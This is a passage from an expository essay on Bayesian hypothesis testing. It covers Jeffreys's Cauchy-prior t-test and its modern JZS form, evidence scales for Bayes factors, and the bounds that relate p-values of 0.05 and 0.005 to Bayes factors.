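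A proper prior leads to Jeffreys's result in the limit as it is made vaguer. Suppose an estimate is 5 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 6 in 10 million. If the prior covers a range of 670,000 standard errors, K is 1. If the range is a hundred times wider, the same data favour the null by 100 to 1.

Jeffreys avoided this by arguing that we are never that ignorant, because suggesting that α is zero already implies some presumption that it is fairly small. The prior must therefore have a finite total, but it must not fall off too fast, or even overwhelming data could not reject the null decisively.

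His treatment of the shared parameters drew criticism too. Robert and colleagues complain that he put an improper prior into both the numerator and the denominator of the Bayes factor without comment, and that statisticians had to supply deeper justifications later. They also call it contentious to assume that a parameter is the same under both hypotheses. Both hypotheses use the symbol σ, but they can lead to very different estimates of it. If ten readings average 5 with a spread of 1, a tester who assumes that the mean is zero has to treat the whole 5 as error and will estimate σ at about 5.1, while a tester who lets the mean vary will estimate it at about 1.

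*Safe Testing* (2019) gives the practice some support from outside Bayesian theory. It proves that the Bayes factor in Jeffreys's t-test with the 1/σ prior is an e-value, which means that if the null is true, the average of BF10 over repeated samples is at most 1, whatever σ is. The improper prior therefore does not make evidence against a true null appear more often than it should.

### What Jeffreys required of a t-test

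The t-test is the standard test of whether the mean of normally distributed measurements is zero when σ is unknown. Its statistic t is the sample mean divided by its estimated standard error, and it replaces z, which requires a known σ.

Only σ provides a scale in this problem for judging whether the mean is large, so Jeffreys put his prior on the standardised effect δ = μ/σ, the mean measured in standard deviations of a single observation. To choose the prior's shape, he considered two extreme kinds of data, which led to two requirements that Ly calls predictive matching and information consistency.

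Predictive matching requires the Bayes factor to be exactly 1 when there are too few data to discriminate between the hypotheses. For example, when σ is unknown, a single reading of 5 may have come from a mean near 5, but a mean of zero with a σ of 7 would produce a reading at least that far from zero almost half the time.

Any prior that gives δ and −δ equal weight, where δ is the standardised effect, meets the requirement. For a single reading x above zero, averaging over σ with the 1/σ prior gives a density of Φ(δ)/x, where Φ(δ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below δ. Under the null, δ is 0 and Φ(0) is ½, so the density is 1/(2x). Under the alternative, we average Φ(δ) over the prior. Because Φ(δ) and Φ(−δ) add up to 1, equal weights make this average ½ too, so K is 1.

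A symmetric prior is therefore enough to meet the requirement. A researcher whose theory predicts a positive effect may not want a symmetric prior. If the prior is restricted to positive values, a single positive reading can favour the alternative, but never by more than 2 to 1. *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* (2017) allows asymmetric priors and measures how far each one departs from the requirement.

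Information consistency concerns the opposite extreme, where two or more readings agree exactly on some value other than zero. Jeffreys held that we would then take σ to be zero and the mean to be that value, so K should be 0 and the evidence for an effect unlimited.

This depends on the tails of the prior. Perfect agreement among n readings suggests a tiny σ, and so a huge δ. When δ is large, the marginal likelihood of such data grows in proportion to δⁿ⁻¹. The evidence is unlimited only if the average of this quantity over the prior is infinite:

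∫ f(δ) δⁿ⁻¹ dδ = ∞, taken over positive δ

A normal prior fails for every n, because its tails fall so fast that all these averages are finite. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1, BF10 can never exceed (1 + n)^((n−1)/2):

| Number of readings in perfect agreement | Largest possible BF10 with a normal prior |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 36 |
| 10 | about 49,000 |

Jeffreys had made a similar mistake himself. In the 1939 edition he used a prior whose tails fall like 1/δ³, and a detailed numerical check later showed that with two readings K could never go below 0.47, however closely they agreed. For the 1948 edition he chose the simplest function that meets both requirements for every sample size, the Cauchy distribution:

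f(δ) = 1 / [π(1 + δ²)]

The Cauchy prior is symmetric, so it satisfies predictive matching. Its tails fall as 1/δ², just slowly enough to make the integral infinite for two readings. It gives half its weight to effects between −1 and 1, and 6 per cent to effects beyond 10 in either direction, which a standard normal distribution practically excludes.

Information consistency is a weak practical reason to prefer the Cauchy prior. The requirement matters only in tiny samples, because with ten readings the normal prior's limit is already too high to matter in practice. Even in tiny samples, the Bayes factor under the Cauchy prior grows slowly as the readings get closer together. Readings of 5.00 and 5.01 give a t of about 1,000 but a BF10 of only about 8, and making the agreement ten times closer adds less than 3 to BF10. Two readings may also coincide because the instrument rounds them. The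 requirement is more useful as a check on a test's logic, since a method that treats perfect agreement as weak evidence is flawed.

Jeffreys also gave his prior a physical meaning. Many physicists of his time distrusted averages because systematic errors remain however many readings one takes. He noticed that one version of their view would be exactly right if errors followed a Cauchy distribution, because the mean of many Cauchy errors is no more accurate than a single one. Studies showed that real errors are much closer to normal, so he rejected the Cauchy for random error. He kept it for systematic differences, but placed half of the prior probability on no difference. He justified scaling it by σ by saying that people who take care to reduce random error usually take care over systematic error too.

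A Cauchy distribution of any width meets both requirements, and Jeffreys simply took a width of 1. His survey of scientific practice gives this choice some support, since experimental physicists usually expected systematic errors about as large as the standard error of one observation. But he also reported that astronomers were looking for effects a tenth that size, and he excluded their case because he wanted a theory for the early stages of a subject. Robert and colleagues call the width arbitrary and consider it the proposal's main drawback, because it clearly affects the result.

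The exact K for this test requires numerical integration, which was laborious in 1948, so Jeffreys derived an approximation. With ν = n − 1, the number of degrees of freedom, it is

K ≈ √(πν/2) × (1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν−1)/2)

For large ν the last factor becomes exp(−t²/2), and the formula takes the familiar form with A = √(π/2), or about 1.25. Near zero the Cauchy prior thus acts like a flat prior with a range of π standard deviations. Jeffreys calculated that a t of 2 supports the two hypotheses equally at about 30 degrees of freedom, as does a t of 3 at about 5,000. He concluded that a t below 2 usually supports the null and a t above 3 usually supports an effect.

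Robert and colleagues report that this approximation can be far off for ten observations, and that the error always counts against the null. But the formula they print has the exponent −(ν+1)/2, where Jeffreys's derivation gives −(ν−1)/2. For ten observations and a t of 3, the exact K is 0.23, Jeffreys's formula gives 0.235, and the printed one gives 0.12. If they used the printed formula in their comparison, much of the error they found came from their exponent rather than from Jeffreys's approximation.

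### From one prior to general criteria

Jeffreys hoped to generalize the Cauchy prior into a rule for all tests. He used the divergence J, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two normal distributions with the same σ and means of 0 and μ, J equals μ²/σ², and the Cauchy prior on δ is equivalent to a uniform prior on the angle whose tangent is √J. His rule was to compute J for any pair of hypotheses and give that angle a uniform prior.

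Jeffreys himself found difficulties with the rule. In a two-by-two table, J depends on whether the experimenter fixed the row totals or the column totals in advance, which should hardly affect the test. If the null hypothesis sets a chance at exactly 1, J is infinite for every other value, so the rule puts all the alternative's weight on 1 as well and the two hypotheses coincide. For chances he mostly kept his simpler uniform priors. Robert and colleagues add that J has no sign, so the rule cannot always distinguish positive effects from negative ones. They still find the idea interesting, and say it has had few followers.

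The Cauchy prior survived decades of neglect, as Ly recounts. In 1980 Arnold Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended it to regression, where a test may involve many coefficients at once, but the integrals became harder to compute as the number of coefficients grew. In 2008 Liang and colleagues reduced the work to a single integral by treating the Cauchy as a mixture of normal distributions. If we draw a variance g from a suitable distribution and then draw δ from a normal distribution with variance g, δ follows a Cauchy distribution. The Bayes factor has a simple formula for each g, which leaves only the average over g to compute.

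Rouder and colleagues introduced this version to psychologists in 2009. It is now called the JZS test, after Jeffreys, Zellner and Siow, although Ly notes that the 1948 edition already contained every idea needed for the t-test. Researchers can run it in BayesFactor, a package for the programming language R, or in JASP, a free program whose name stands for "Jeffreys's Amazing Statistics Program".

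Both programs set the width of the Cauchy prior for the t-test at 0.707 instead of 1, so half its weight is on effects between −0.707 and 0.707. This prior gives 39 per cent of its weight to effects between −0.5 and 0.5, the range below what psychologists call a medium effect, compared with 30 per cent at Jeffreys's width of 1. In *Simulation Studies as a Tool to Understand Bayes Factors*, van Ravenzwaaij and Etz (2021) drew a thousand values from a standard normal prior and found 38.5 per cent of them in the same range. One of the main objections to default priors is that such weights may not suit a field in which most effects are small.

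Statisticians have also tried to state what a default prior should achieve in general. Liang and colleagues showed that Zellner and Siow's version is also consistent in the ordinary sense, meaning that the evidence for the true hypothesis grows without limit as data accumulate. In *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection*, Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) observed that many authors had proposed criteria but none had become dominant. They put the most compelling criteria into general form, added a new one, and used the full set to derive a prior for choosing the variables in a linear regression. Ly describes this work as a generalisation of Jeffreys's procedure.

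However, the Cauchy prior does not do well by every standard. *Safe Testing* ranks tests by how fast evidence against a false null accumulates in the worst case, and its proof of optimality covers a normal prior but not the Cauchy. The proof requires a prior with light enough tails, but information consistency requires heavy tails. Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, went further and argued for Kamary and colleagues' approach, which treats the two hypotheses as components of a mixture and estimates the weight of each.

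### A worked example

In 2023 the psychologist Gerald Haeffel and colleagues published data on cognitive vulnerability, a style of thinking that makes people more prone to depression. On their questionnaire, 110 American undergraduates averaged 4.25 and 104 Western adults averaged 4.12. An ordinary t-test gives t = 1.11 and a p-value of 0.27, so the difference is not statistically significant.

In the Bayesian test, the null hypothesis is that the two population means are equal. The alternative places a Cauchy prior with the default width of 0.707 on their difference, measured in standard deviations. Ly explains that n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) replaces n when there are two groups. Here that is 110 × 104/214 = 53.5, and its square root is 7.31.

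The basic formula is enough to find K by hand. The estimated effect is t/7.31 = 0.152. At that point the height of the Cauchy prior is

f(0.152) = 1 / [π × 0.707 × (1 + (0.152/0.707)²)] = 0.430

The correction for the alternative's spread is then 7.31/(2.507 × 0.430) = 6.8, and the factor for the null's misfit is exp(−1.11²/2) = 0.54. Their product is 3.7, which matches the software's result. The data are 3.7 times as probable if the group means are equal as they are under this alternative.

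Van Ravenzwaaij and Etz show that simulation gives the same kind of answer as the integral. We generate many experiments in which the true effect is zero, and equally many in which it is drawn from the Cauchy prior, then count how many in each batch produce a result close to the observed one. In this example, the batch with no true effect would contain about 3.7 times as many such results.

Someone who starts with even odds should now give the null a probability of 79 per cent, and someone who was 80 per cent sure of a difference should now be 52 per cent sure. With Jeffreys's own width of 1, K would be about 5.1.

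The support for the null comes entirely from the correction for spread. An alternative that fixed the effect at 0.152 in advance would have made the data about 1.9 times as probable as the null does. The Cauchy alternative makes the data less probable than the null does because it puts more than half its weight on effects larger than 0.5 in either direction, which these data nearly rule out. The result is therefore evidence against a difference of the size that the default prior treats as likely, but it provides little evidence about a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

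A researcher who predicted the direction of an effect can use only the half of the prior that lies in that direction. Ly gives an example with groups of 48 and 51, a t of 2.73 and a p-value of 0.008. A symmetric Cauchy prior with a width of 1 gives a BF10 of 4.6. If the alternative allows only positive effects, the prior is twice as high over the values that fit the data, and the BF10 rises to 9.2.

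## What counts as strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale?

In the appendix to *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys sorted values of K into six grades, which give readers a standard for interpreting a Bayes factor such as 4.6 or 9.2. The boundaries are half a power of ten apart, at 1, 10^(−1/2), 10^(−1), 10^(−3/2) and 10^(−2). BF10 is 1/K, so it rises as K falls.

| Grade | K | BF10 | Jeffreys's description | Probability of the alternative at prior odds of 1 to 1 |
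|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | below 1 | Null hypothesis supported | below 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 0.32 | 1 to 3.2 | Evidence against the null, but "not worth more than a bare mention" | 50–76% |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.1 | 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 76–91% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.032 | 10 to 32 | Strong | 91–97% |
| 4 | 0.032 to 0.01 | 32 to 100 | Very strong | 97–99% |
| 5 | below 0.01 | above 100 | Decisive | above 99% |

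Some of Jeffreys's own applications illustrate the grades. In a trial of a tuberculosis vaccine, researchers inoculated 19 of 30 cattle and then infected all 30. The disease killed or seriously affected 6 of the 19 inoculated animals and 8 of the 11 unprotected ones. BF10 is 2.7, which is only grade 1, although an uncorrected chi-squared test of the same data gives a p-value of 0.03. Jeffreys also analysed data on the twins of convicted criminals. Ten of the 13 identical twins also had convictions, compared with 2 of the 17 non-identical twins, and BF10 is 171, which is decisive.

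Evidence for a small effect can still receive a high grade. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon recorded 315,672 throws of dice, of which 33.77 per cent showed a 5 or a 6, when fair dice should give 33.33 per cent. Jeffreys calculated odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of a bias, which is decisive evidence on his scale, although the difference is less than half a percentage point. He thought that the small pits marking the spots made the faces with 5 and 6 slightly lighter.

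### Where the cut points came from

Jeffreys did not derive the boundaries from his theory. He wrote that K "is not a physical magnitude" and serves only to grade how decisive the evidence is, so it seldom matters if K is wrong by a factor of 3. Each grade from 1 to 4 spans a factor of √10, or about 3.16, so an error of a factor of 3 moves a result by one grade at most. Aust and colleagues use Jeffreys's factor of 3 as the margin of error when they check an approximate Bayes factor against an exact one.

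Jeffreys was less tolerant of errors that could shift a result by several grades. Suppose an astronomer reports an estimate of 5 ± 2 from 200 observations. Before rounding, it might have been 4.5 ± 2.5, which supports the null, or 5.5 ± 1.5, which is very strong evidence against it. Jeffreys therefore condemned giving a standard error to only one significant figure.

Jeffreys also compared his grades with significance levels, writing that people who used significance tests spoke of the 5 per cent point much as he would speak of K = 10^(−1/2), and of the 1 per cent point as he would speak of K = 10^(−1). Wagenmakers and Ly trace this remark through all three editions of the book. Jeffreys added that for moderate numbers of observations "the points are not very different".

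His formulas support this correspondence only for quite small samples. For a test of whether a coin is fair, the large-sample formula is K = √(2n/π) × exp(−z²/2). A result at the 5 per cent point then has a BF10 of 3.2 at about 7 tosses, and one at the 1 per cent point has a BF10 of 10 at about 12. By 50 tosses, these values fall to 1.2 and 4.9. The correspondence is therefore a better guide to how seriously Jeffreys wanted readers to take each grade than to how p-values convert into Bayes factors.

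Even Jeffreys did not apply his labels consistently. Five heads in five tosses give a BF10 of 16/3, or about 5.3, when a fair coin is tested against a uniform alternative. On the scale in his appendix, this is substantial evidence. But in the chapter on significance tests, he compared these odds to those of drawing a white ball from a box of sixteen white and three black, and judged that they "would be hardly worth more than a passing mention in a scientific paper".

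### Why support for a null builds slowly

Jeffreys gave five grades to evidence against the null and only one to evidence for it. Aust and colleagues use the same labels in both directions, so a BF01 of 5 is moderate evidence for the null. This is consistent, since a factor of 5 changes the odds equally either way, but the two kinds of evidence require very different amounts of data.

For a coin that lands heads a times and tails b times, with a uniform prior on the chance of heads under the alternative,

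K = [(a + b + 1)! / (a! b!)] × (1/2)^(a+b)

Seven heads in seven tosses give K = 8/128, or 16 to 1 against a fair coin. Jeffreys rounded this to 10 to 1 in a 1938 article. Six heads in six tosses give slightly less than 10 to 1 against it. Support of 10 to 1 for a fair coin requires about 80 heads and 80 tails, enough data to estimate the chance of heads with a standard error of 0.04.

The difference comes from the probability each hypothesis gives the next toss. After a run of n heads, the uniform alternative gives another head a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), while the fair coin gives it 1/2. Each further head multiplies BF10 by 2(n + 1)/(n + 2), which is close to 2 for a long run. When heads and tails are level, however, both hypotheses give the next toss a probability of 1/2, so that toss leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. The toss after it slightly favours the fair coin if it makes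 the totals level again. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more of each raises K by only 1 per cent.

Less extreme data show the same pattern:

| Tosses | BF01 if 50% are heads | BF10 if 60% are heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 16 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 22 million |

The alternative includes chances of heads such as 0.51 and 0.501, which predict an even split almost as well as 0.5 does. Balanced data can rule out a chance of 0.8, but never every value close to 0.5. Support for the null therefore grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, whereas evidence against a false null eventually grows exponentially. Eleven heads in a row are decisive evidence against a fair coin, but reaching a K of 100 in favour of a fair coin would take about 15,700 evenly split tosses.

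Any smooth prior that gives weight to values next to the null has this effect. Aust and colleagues work out the limit for a unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation. Their approximate BF01 cannot exceed √n, however well the data agree with the null, so a study with 20 observations can reach at most 4.5. Strong evidence for the null needs at least 100 observations, and a BF01 of 100 needs at least 10,000. A researcher who hopes to show that an effect is absent should check this limit before collecting data, because under such a prior a small study cannot strongly support the null even if the null is exactly true.

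### Other ways to mark the scale

Etz and Wagenmakers note that Turing, in his codebreaking, measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Jeffreys's boundaries are at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 decibans. Logarithms are convenient because, when two simple hypotheses are compared, the Bayes factors from independent observations multiply, so their decibans add. For example, each head adds about 3 decibans in favour of a two-headed coin over a fair one. I. J. Good, Turing's assistant, thought that 1 deciban, a factor of about 1.26, was roughly the smallest change in belief that people notice in everyday life.

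The statistician Richard Royall replaced the verbal labels with a physical comparison. One urn contains only white balls, and another contains half white and half black. Someone picks an urn and draws balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. Every white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall considered fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he considered strong. A reader can judge a Bayes factor of 11 by how convincing they would find three or four white balls in a row.

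Two later scales change Jeffreys's boundaries or wording. As StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* explains, Kass and Raftery (1995) dropped one category and raised the thresholds for strong and very strong evidence, with boundaries at 3, 20 and 150. Lee and Wagenmakers (2014) used 3, 10, 30 and 100, and changed "substantial" to "moderate" because they thought the original word sounded too decisive.

| Result | BF10 | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
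|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle vaccine | 2.7 | Bare mention | Barely worth mentioning | Anecdotal |
| 5 heads in 5 tosses, uniform alternative | 5.3 | Substantial | Positive | Moderate |
| 61 heads in 100 tosses, alternative θ = 0.6 | 11.2 | Strong | Positive | Strong |
| 5 heads in 5 tosses, two-headed alternative | 32 | Very strong | Strong | Very strong |
| Twins of convicted criminals | 171 | Decisive | Very strong | Extreme |

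The scales differ partly because they use round numbers in different units. Jeffreys used powers of ten. Kass and Raftery also stated their bands as twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, with boundaries at 2, 6 and 10, which correspond to Bayes factors of 2.7, 20.1 and 148. Royall's benchmarks are powers of two. None of these choices is based on a finding that evidence changes in kind at 10, 20 or 32.

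### Can one scale serve every question?

Jeffreys's descriptions assume that both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, which he called the standard case. He wrote that when K is 0.1 or less "we can have strong confidence that a result will survive future investigation". That is a statement about belief, so it depends on those starting probabilities. In the standard case, a BF10 of 10 (a K of 0.1) makes the alternative 91 per cent probable.

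If the prior odds are instead 1 to 1,000, as they might be for a gene picked from a thousand of which only about one affects a disease, the same BF10 of 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1,000, or a 1 per cent probability for the alternative. Even a BF10 of 100, the threshold of "decisive", raises that probability to only 9 per cent. A BF10 of 10,000 would be needed to raise it to 91 per cent.

The Bayes factor multiplies the odds by 10 in both cases, which is a good reason to have a common scale for evidence, as long as its words describe how far the data shift the odds. "Strong" can describe that shift. For the top grade, Lee and Wagenmakers's "extreme" is a better word than "decisive", because whether evidence is decisive depends on the prior odds and the consequences of a mistake.

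The consequences of a wrong conclusion also vary between fields. Kass and Raftery acknowledged that the interpretation of a Bayes factor may depend on context, and cited the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should convict a defendant only if the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1. An investigator deciding whether to repeat a cheap experiment could reasonably act on odds of 3 to 1.

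### Labels or numbers?

The case against verbal labels is that they discard information and create boundaries where the evidence has none. Bayes factors of 9.9 and 10.1 are practically the same, but on Jeffreys's scale the first is labelled substantial and the second strong. Bayes factors of 10.1 and 31 are both labelled strong, although one is three times the other. Even experts mislabel values near the boundaries. Aust and colleagues call the 32 to 1 evidence for a two-headed coin "strong" and cite Lee and Wagenmakers's scale, on which 32 is just inside "very strong". A label also leaves out which alternative hypothesis was used to calculate the Bayes factor. Getting 61 heads in 100 tosses is strong evidence against a fair coin if the alternative is θ = 0.6, but worth only a bare mention if the alternative is a uniform distribution over θ.

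P-values have the same problem. Aust and colleagues compare two published sets of labels for them, one of which puts p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 one grade higher than the other does. They also show that no fixed set of labels for p-values can match the grades for Bayes factors at every sample size. With a unit-information prior, a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a BF10 of 11.1 when the effective sample size is 8, and 5.5 when it is 80. On Lee and Wagenmakers's scale, the first is strong evidence and the second is moderate.

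The argument for labels is that most readers have no feel for the numbers. Someone used to p-values may take any Bayes factor above 1 as support for a discovery, and the label "not worth more than a bare mention" is a useful warning against that. Labels also lose less precision than they seem to, because switching to another equally reasonable prior can often change a Bayes factor by a factor of 2 or 3. Reporting 9.9 instead of "about 10" suggests an accuracy that the method rarely has.

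This defence justifies printing a label beside the Bayes factor, but not in place of it. Readers who have the number and know which hypotheses it compares can apply their own prior odds and look up any of the scales. If a paper says only that the evidence was "strong", they cannot recover the number and may not know whether the word meant a factor of 10 or of 20.

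## How much evidence against the null is a p-value of 0.05?

A p-value cannot determine a Bayes factor, because it does not specify the alternative hypothesis. It can give an upper bound, which is the largest BF10 that any alternative produces for that p-value. If this bound is modest, no alternative has more than modest support from the data.

### The ceiling on BF10

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his co-authors Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage published ceilings of this kind in 1963, and Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, extended them. Suppose an estimate follows a normal distribution with a known standard error and lies z standard errors from the null value. Under the null, its probability density is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The alternative that fits best fixes the parameter exactly at the estimate, where the density is proportional to exp(0), or 1.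 The ratio of the two is

largest BF10 = exp(z²/2)

A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the ceiling on the Bayes factor against the null is exp(1.92), or 6.8. At this ceiling and with even prior odds, the null has a posterior probability of 1/(1 + 6.8), or 12.8 per cent.

Nobody could have stated this alternative in advance, since it puts all its weight on the value the data produced. Berger and Sellke therefore narrowed the choice of priors in steps. Among priors that treat positive and negative effects alike, the one that most favors the alternative puts half its weight on the estimate and half on its mirror image. The second half contributes almost nothing, so the maximum Bayes factor against the null drops to 3.4. If the prior must also never give a larger effect more density than a smaller one, the most favorable choice is uniform within 2.8 standard errors of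 the null, and the maximum is 2.4.

For a normal prior centred on the null, the ceiling takes a few lines to derive. Let s be the standard error, τ the standard deviation of the prior, and v = 1 + τ²/s². Then

BF10 = (1/√v) × exp[(z²/2) × (1 − 1/v)]

A wider prior makes an estimate far from zero less surprising, which raises the exponential factor, but it also spreads the alternative's predictions more thinly, which lowers 1/√v. The best balance is at v = z², where

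largest BF10 = exp[(z² − 1)/2] / z

For a z of 1.96, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the largest BF10 that any normal prior centred on the null can give is 2.1. If z is 1 or less, no such prior gives a BF10 above 1.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, proposed a bound that needs only the p-value. If the null is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If the null is false, small p-values should be more common. One simple way to describe this is the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a lower ξ concentrates the p-values nearer zero. Dividing by the null's density of 1 leaves BF10 = ξp^(ξ−1), which is largest at ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting that value gives

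largest BF10 = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e

At p = 0.05, the bound −1/(e p ln p) on the Bayes factor against the null is 2.46. This is close to the maximum for symmetric priors whose density never increases with distance from the null value, though other priors can give a larger Bayes factor.

| Two-sided p-value | Any prior | Symmetric prior | Symmetric, never rising away from the null | Normal, centred on the null | 1/(−e·p·ln p) |
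|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.46 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 14 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 51 | 26 | 14 | 11 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 225 | 112 | 55 | 41 | 53 |

At even prior odds, a BF10 of 2.46 leaves the null with a probability of 1/(1 + 2.46), or 28.9 per cent. On Jeffreys's scale, such evidence is worth no more than a bare mention. Berger and Sellke also calculated that, for a p-value of 0.05 to leave the null with a probability of 5 per cent, the tester would have to give the null a prior probability of only 15 per cent and choose the symmetric prior for the alternative that most favours it. They doubted that anyone would accept a Bayesian analysis so slanted against the null.

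All these figures are upper bounds on BF10. A prior chosen before seeing the data will usually give a lower value, by an amount that depends on the sample size.

### Why a result at 0.05 is weaker than it looks

Sellke and colleagues restated the problem in terms of frequencies, for readers who distrust priors. They imagined a long series of trials of different drugs, in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23 per cent of the drugs are ineffective, however large or small the effects of the others, and the usual figure is close to 50 per cent. For p-values close to 0.01, the minimum is 7 per cent and the usual figure is about 15 per cent. If two-thirds of all the drugs are ineffective, the minimum at 0.05 rises to 35 per cent.

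A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence against the null because real effects do not often produce such p-values either. When a drug does nothing, 1 per cent of trials give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. When its true effect is two standard errors, 3.7 per cent do, which is close to the maximum for any effect size. An effect of half a standard error gives such p-values only slightly more often than no effect. An effect of four standard errors gives them about half as often as no effect, because it usually produces a much smaller p-value.

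Learning only that p was 0.05 or less is different evidence from learning its exact value. A p-value of 0.05 or less has a probability of 5 per cent under the null and is almost certain if the effect is very large, so BF10 can be as high as 20. At even prior odds, the null's probability can then fall to 4.8 per cent, close to what many readers expect from a significant result. Berger and Sellke compared this with a weighing scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light to show that the true weight is more than 100, perhaps far more. Without the flash, a reading of 100 means 100. A p-value of 0.049 is like the reading without the flash, so a researcher who reports it only as "p < 0.05" discards information.

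### The one-sided reply

George Casella and Roger Berger (not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke) replied in the same issue with *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987). They argued that few experimenters want to show merely that a difference exists. Most want to show that a new treatment is better, so the null is that the effect is zero or negative, and the alternative is that it is positive.

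The conflict can disappear when the question is whether the effect is positive. With a flat prior over all effects, positive and negative, the posterior distribution is a normal curve centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The area below zero is the probability that the effect is not positive, and it equals the one-sided p-value. Aust and colleagues trace this result to Jeffreys. Casella and Berger proved that, for normal data and symmetric priors that peak at zero, the p-value is the lowest posterior probability the null can have.

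Casella and Berger blamed the gap between the p-value and the null's posterior probability in two-sided tests on the lump of prior probability at a single point. When they tested an effect of exactly zero against a positive effect, with half the prior probability on zero, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 still left the null with a probability of at least 21 per cent. Whether the test is one-sided or two-sided therefore makes little difference. If the null also allows negative effects, some of its prior probability lies on values that fit a positive estimate badly, and its posterior probability falls. Putting all of the null's prior probability on zero, the value in the null closest to the estimate, makes its posterior probability as high as possible. They called this a bias in favour of the null.

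The p-value is a good guide even to direction only when the prior is vague compared with the data. Carl Morris, one of the statisticians who commented on the two papers, gave the example of a candidate, Mr Allen, in a district where elections are always close. Past results suggest that Allen's support is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Three possible polls have nearly the same one-sided p-value:

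| Poll result | One-sided p-value | Probability that Allen is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 voters | 0.021 | 20% |
| 115 of 200 voters | 0.020 | 4.7% |
| 1,046 of 2,000 voters | 0.021 | 2.4% |

A 75 per cent share among 20 voters would be a fluke even if Allen were comfortably ahead, so it is less impressive than it looks. Morris concluded that p-values work well when a study has a good chance of detecting effects of a realistic size, and otherwise generally overstate the evidence against the null.

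Casella and Berger's reply refutes the claim that p-values always exaggerate the evidence against the null, but a p-value of 0.05 is still not strong evidence that an effect exists. With a z of 1.96 and a flat prior, the odds that the effect is positive rather than negative are 39 to 1. The same estimate favours an effect over no effect by at most 2.4 to 1 under the symmetric priors that Berger and Sellke considered reasonable. Both figures are correct, and they differ because an estimate well above zero fits negative values much worse than it fits zero. A researcher who thinks the treatment may do nothing needs the second figure, because the first takes it for granted that there is some effect.

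In their rejoinder, Berger and Sellke gave the example of vitamin C and the common cold. Many people believe that its effect is negligible, so an experimenter who hopes to show a benefit must take that possibility seriously and should not spread its probability over harmful effects that nobody expects. They also argued that the reconciliation supported their own case. If 0.05 means one thing when the question is an effect's direction and another when the question is whether the effect exists, readers cannot interpret a p-value without knowing which question was tested. James Berger still granted in 2003 that the two approaches often give similar numbers for one-sided hypotheses. Statisticians separately dispute whether an effect of exactly zero is ever credible.

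Another commentator, I. J. Good, thought p-values and Bayes factors were both here to stay. He hoped scientists would learn to treat a p-value of about 0.05 as a reason to collect more evidence, not a good reason to reject the null.

### How often the two measures disagree in print

In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (2011), Wetzels and colleagues calculated default Bayes factors for 855 recently published t-tests. The p-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed on which hypothesis the data supported, but often disagreed on how strongly. Of the results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 70 per cent had a Bayes factor below 3, in the "anecdotal" range.

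Part of this finding follows from the mathematics. For p-values above about 0.037, the Bayes factor against the null is always below 3 under a symmetric prior whose density never increases with distance from the null, and the default Cauchy prior is of this kind. For p-values closer to 0.01, the ceiling is between 3 and 8, and the result depends on the sample size and the width of the prior. A narrower prior would have moved some results out of the anecdotal range. The survey shows that psychologists routinely published results in that range as significant. It does not test which measure is right, since both are calculated from the same t and sample size.

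### The 2016 statement and the 0.005 proposal

By then, psychologists had a more pressing reason to worry about such results. In the early 2010s, systematic attempts to repeat published studies began to fail, in some cases more than half the time (Matthews, 2026). One suspected cause was p-hacking, which means adjusting the data or analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05.

The American Statistical Association (ASA) responded in March 2016 with its statement on p-values. The statement corrects misreadings and advises against basing scientific conclusions or policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Its last principle is that a p-value by itself is not a good measure of evidence about a hypothesis. The statement did not name a replacement, and Matthews complained a year later that it focused too much on what researchers should not do.

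In 2018 the economist Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors, including James Berger, proposed lowering the threshold for "statistically significant" from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and calling results between the two "suggestive". The proposal built on work by one co-author, Valen Johnson, whose *Revised standards for statistical evidence* (2013) matched significance levels to Bayes factor thresholds by constructing Bayesian tests that reject the null for the same data as the classical ones.

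Berger (2019) used these ceilings to justify the new threshold of 0.005. He called odds of 2.44 to 1 at a p-value of 0.05 "hardly compelling" and said that 13.9 to 1 at 0.005 would be reasonably strong. The 2018 proposal gave a range of 14 to 26 for 0.005, where the upper figure is the ceiling for symmetric priors.

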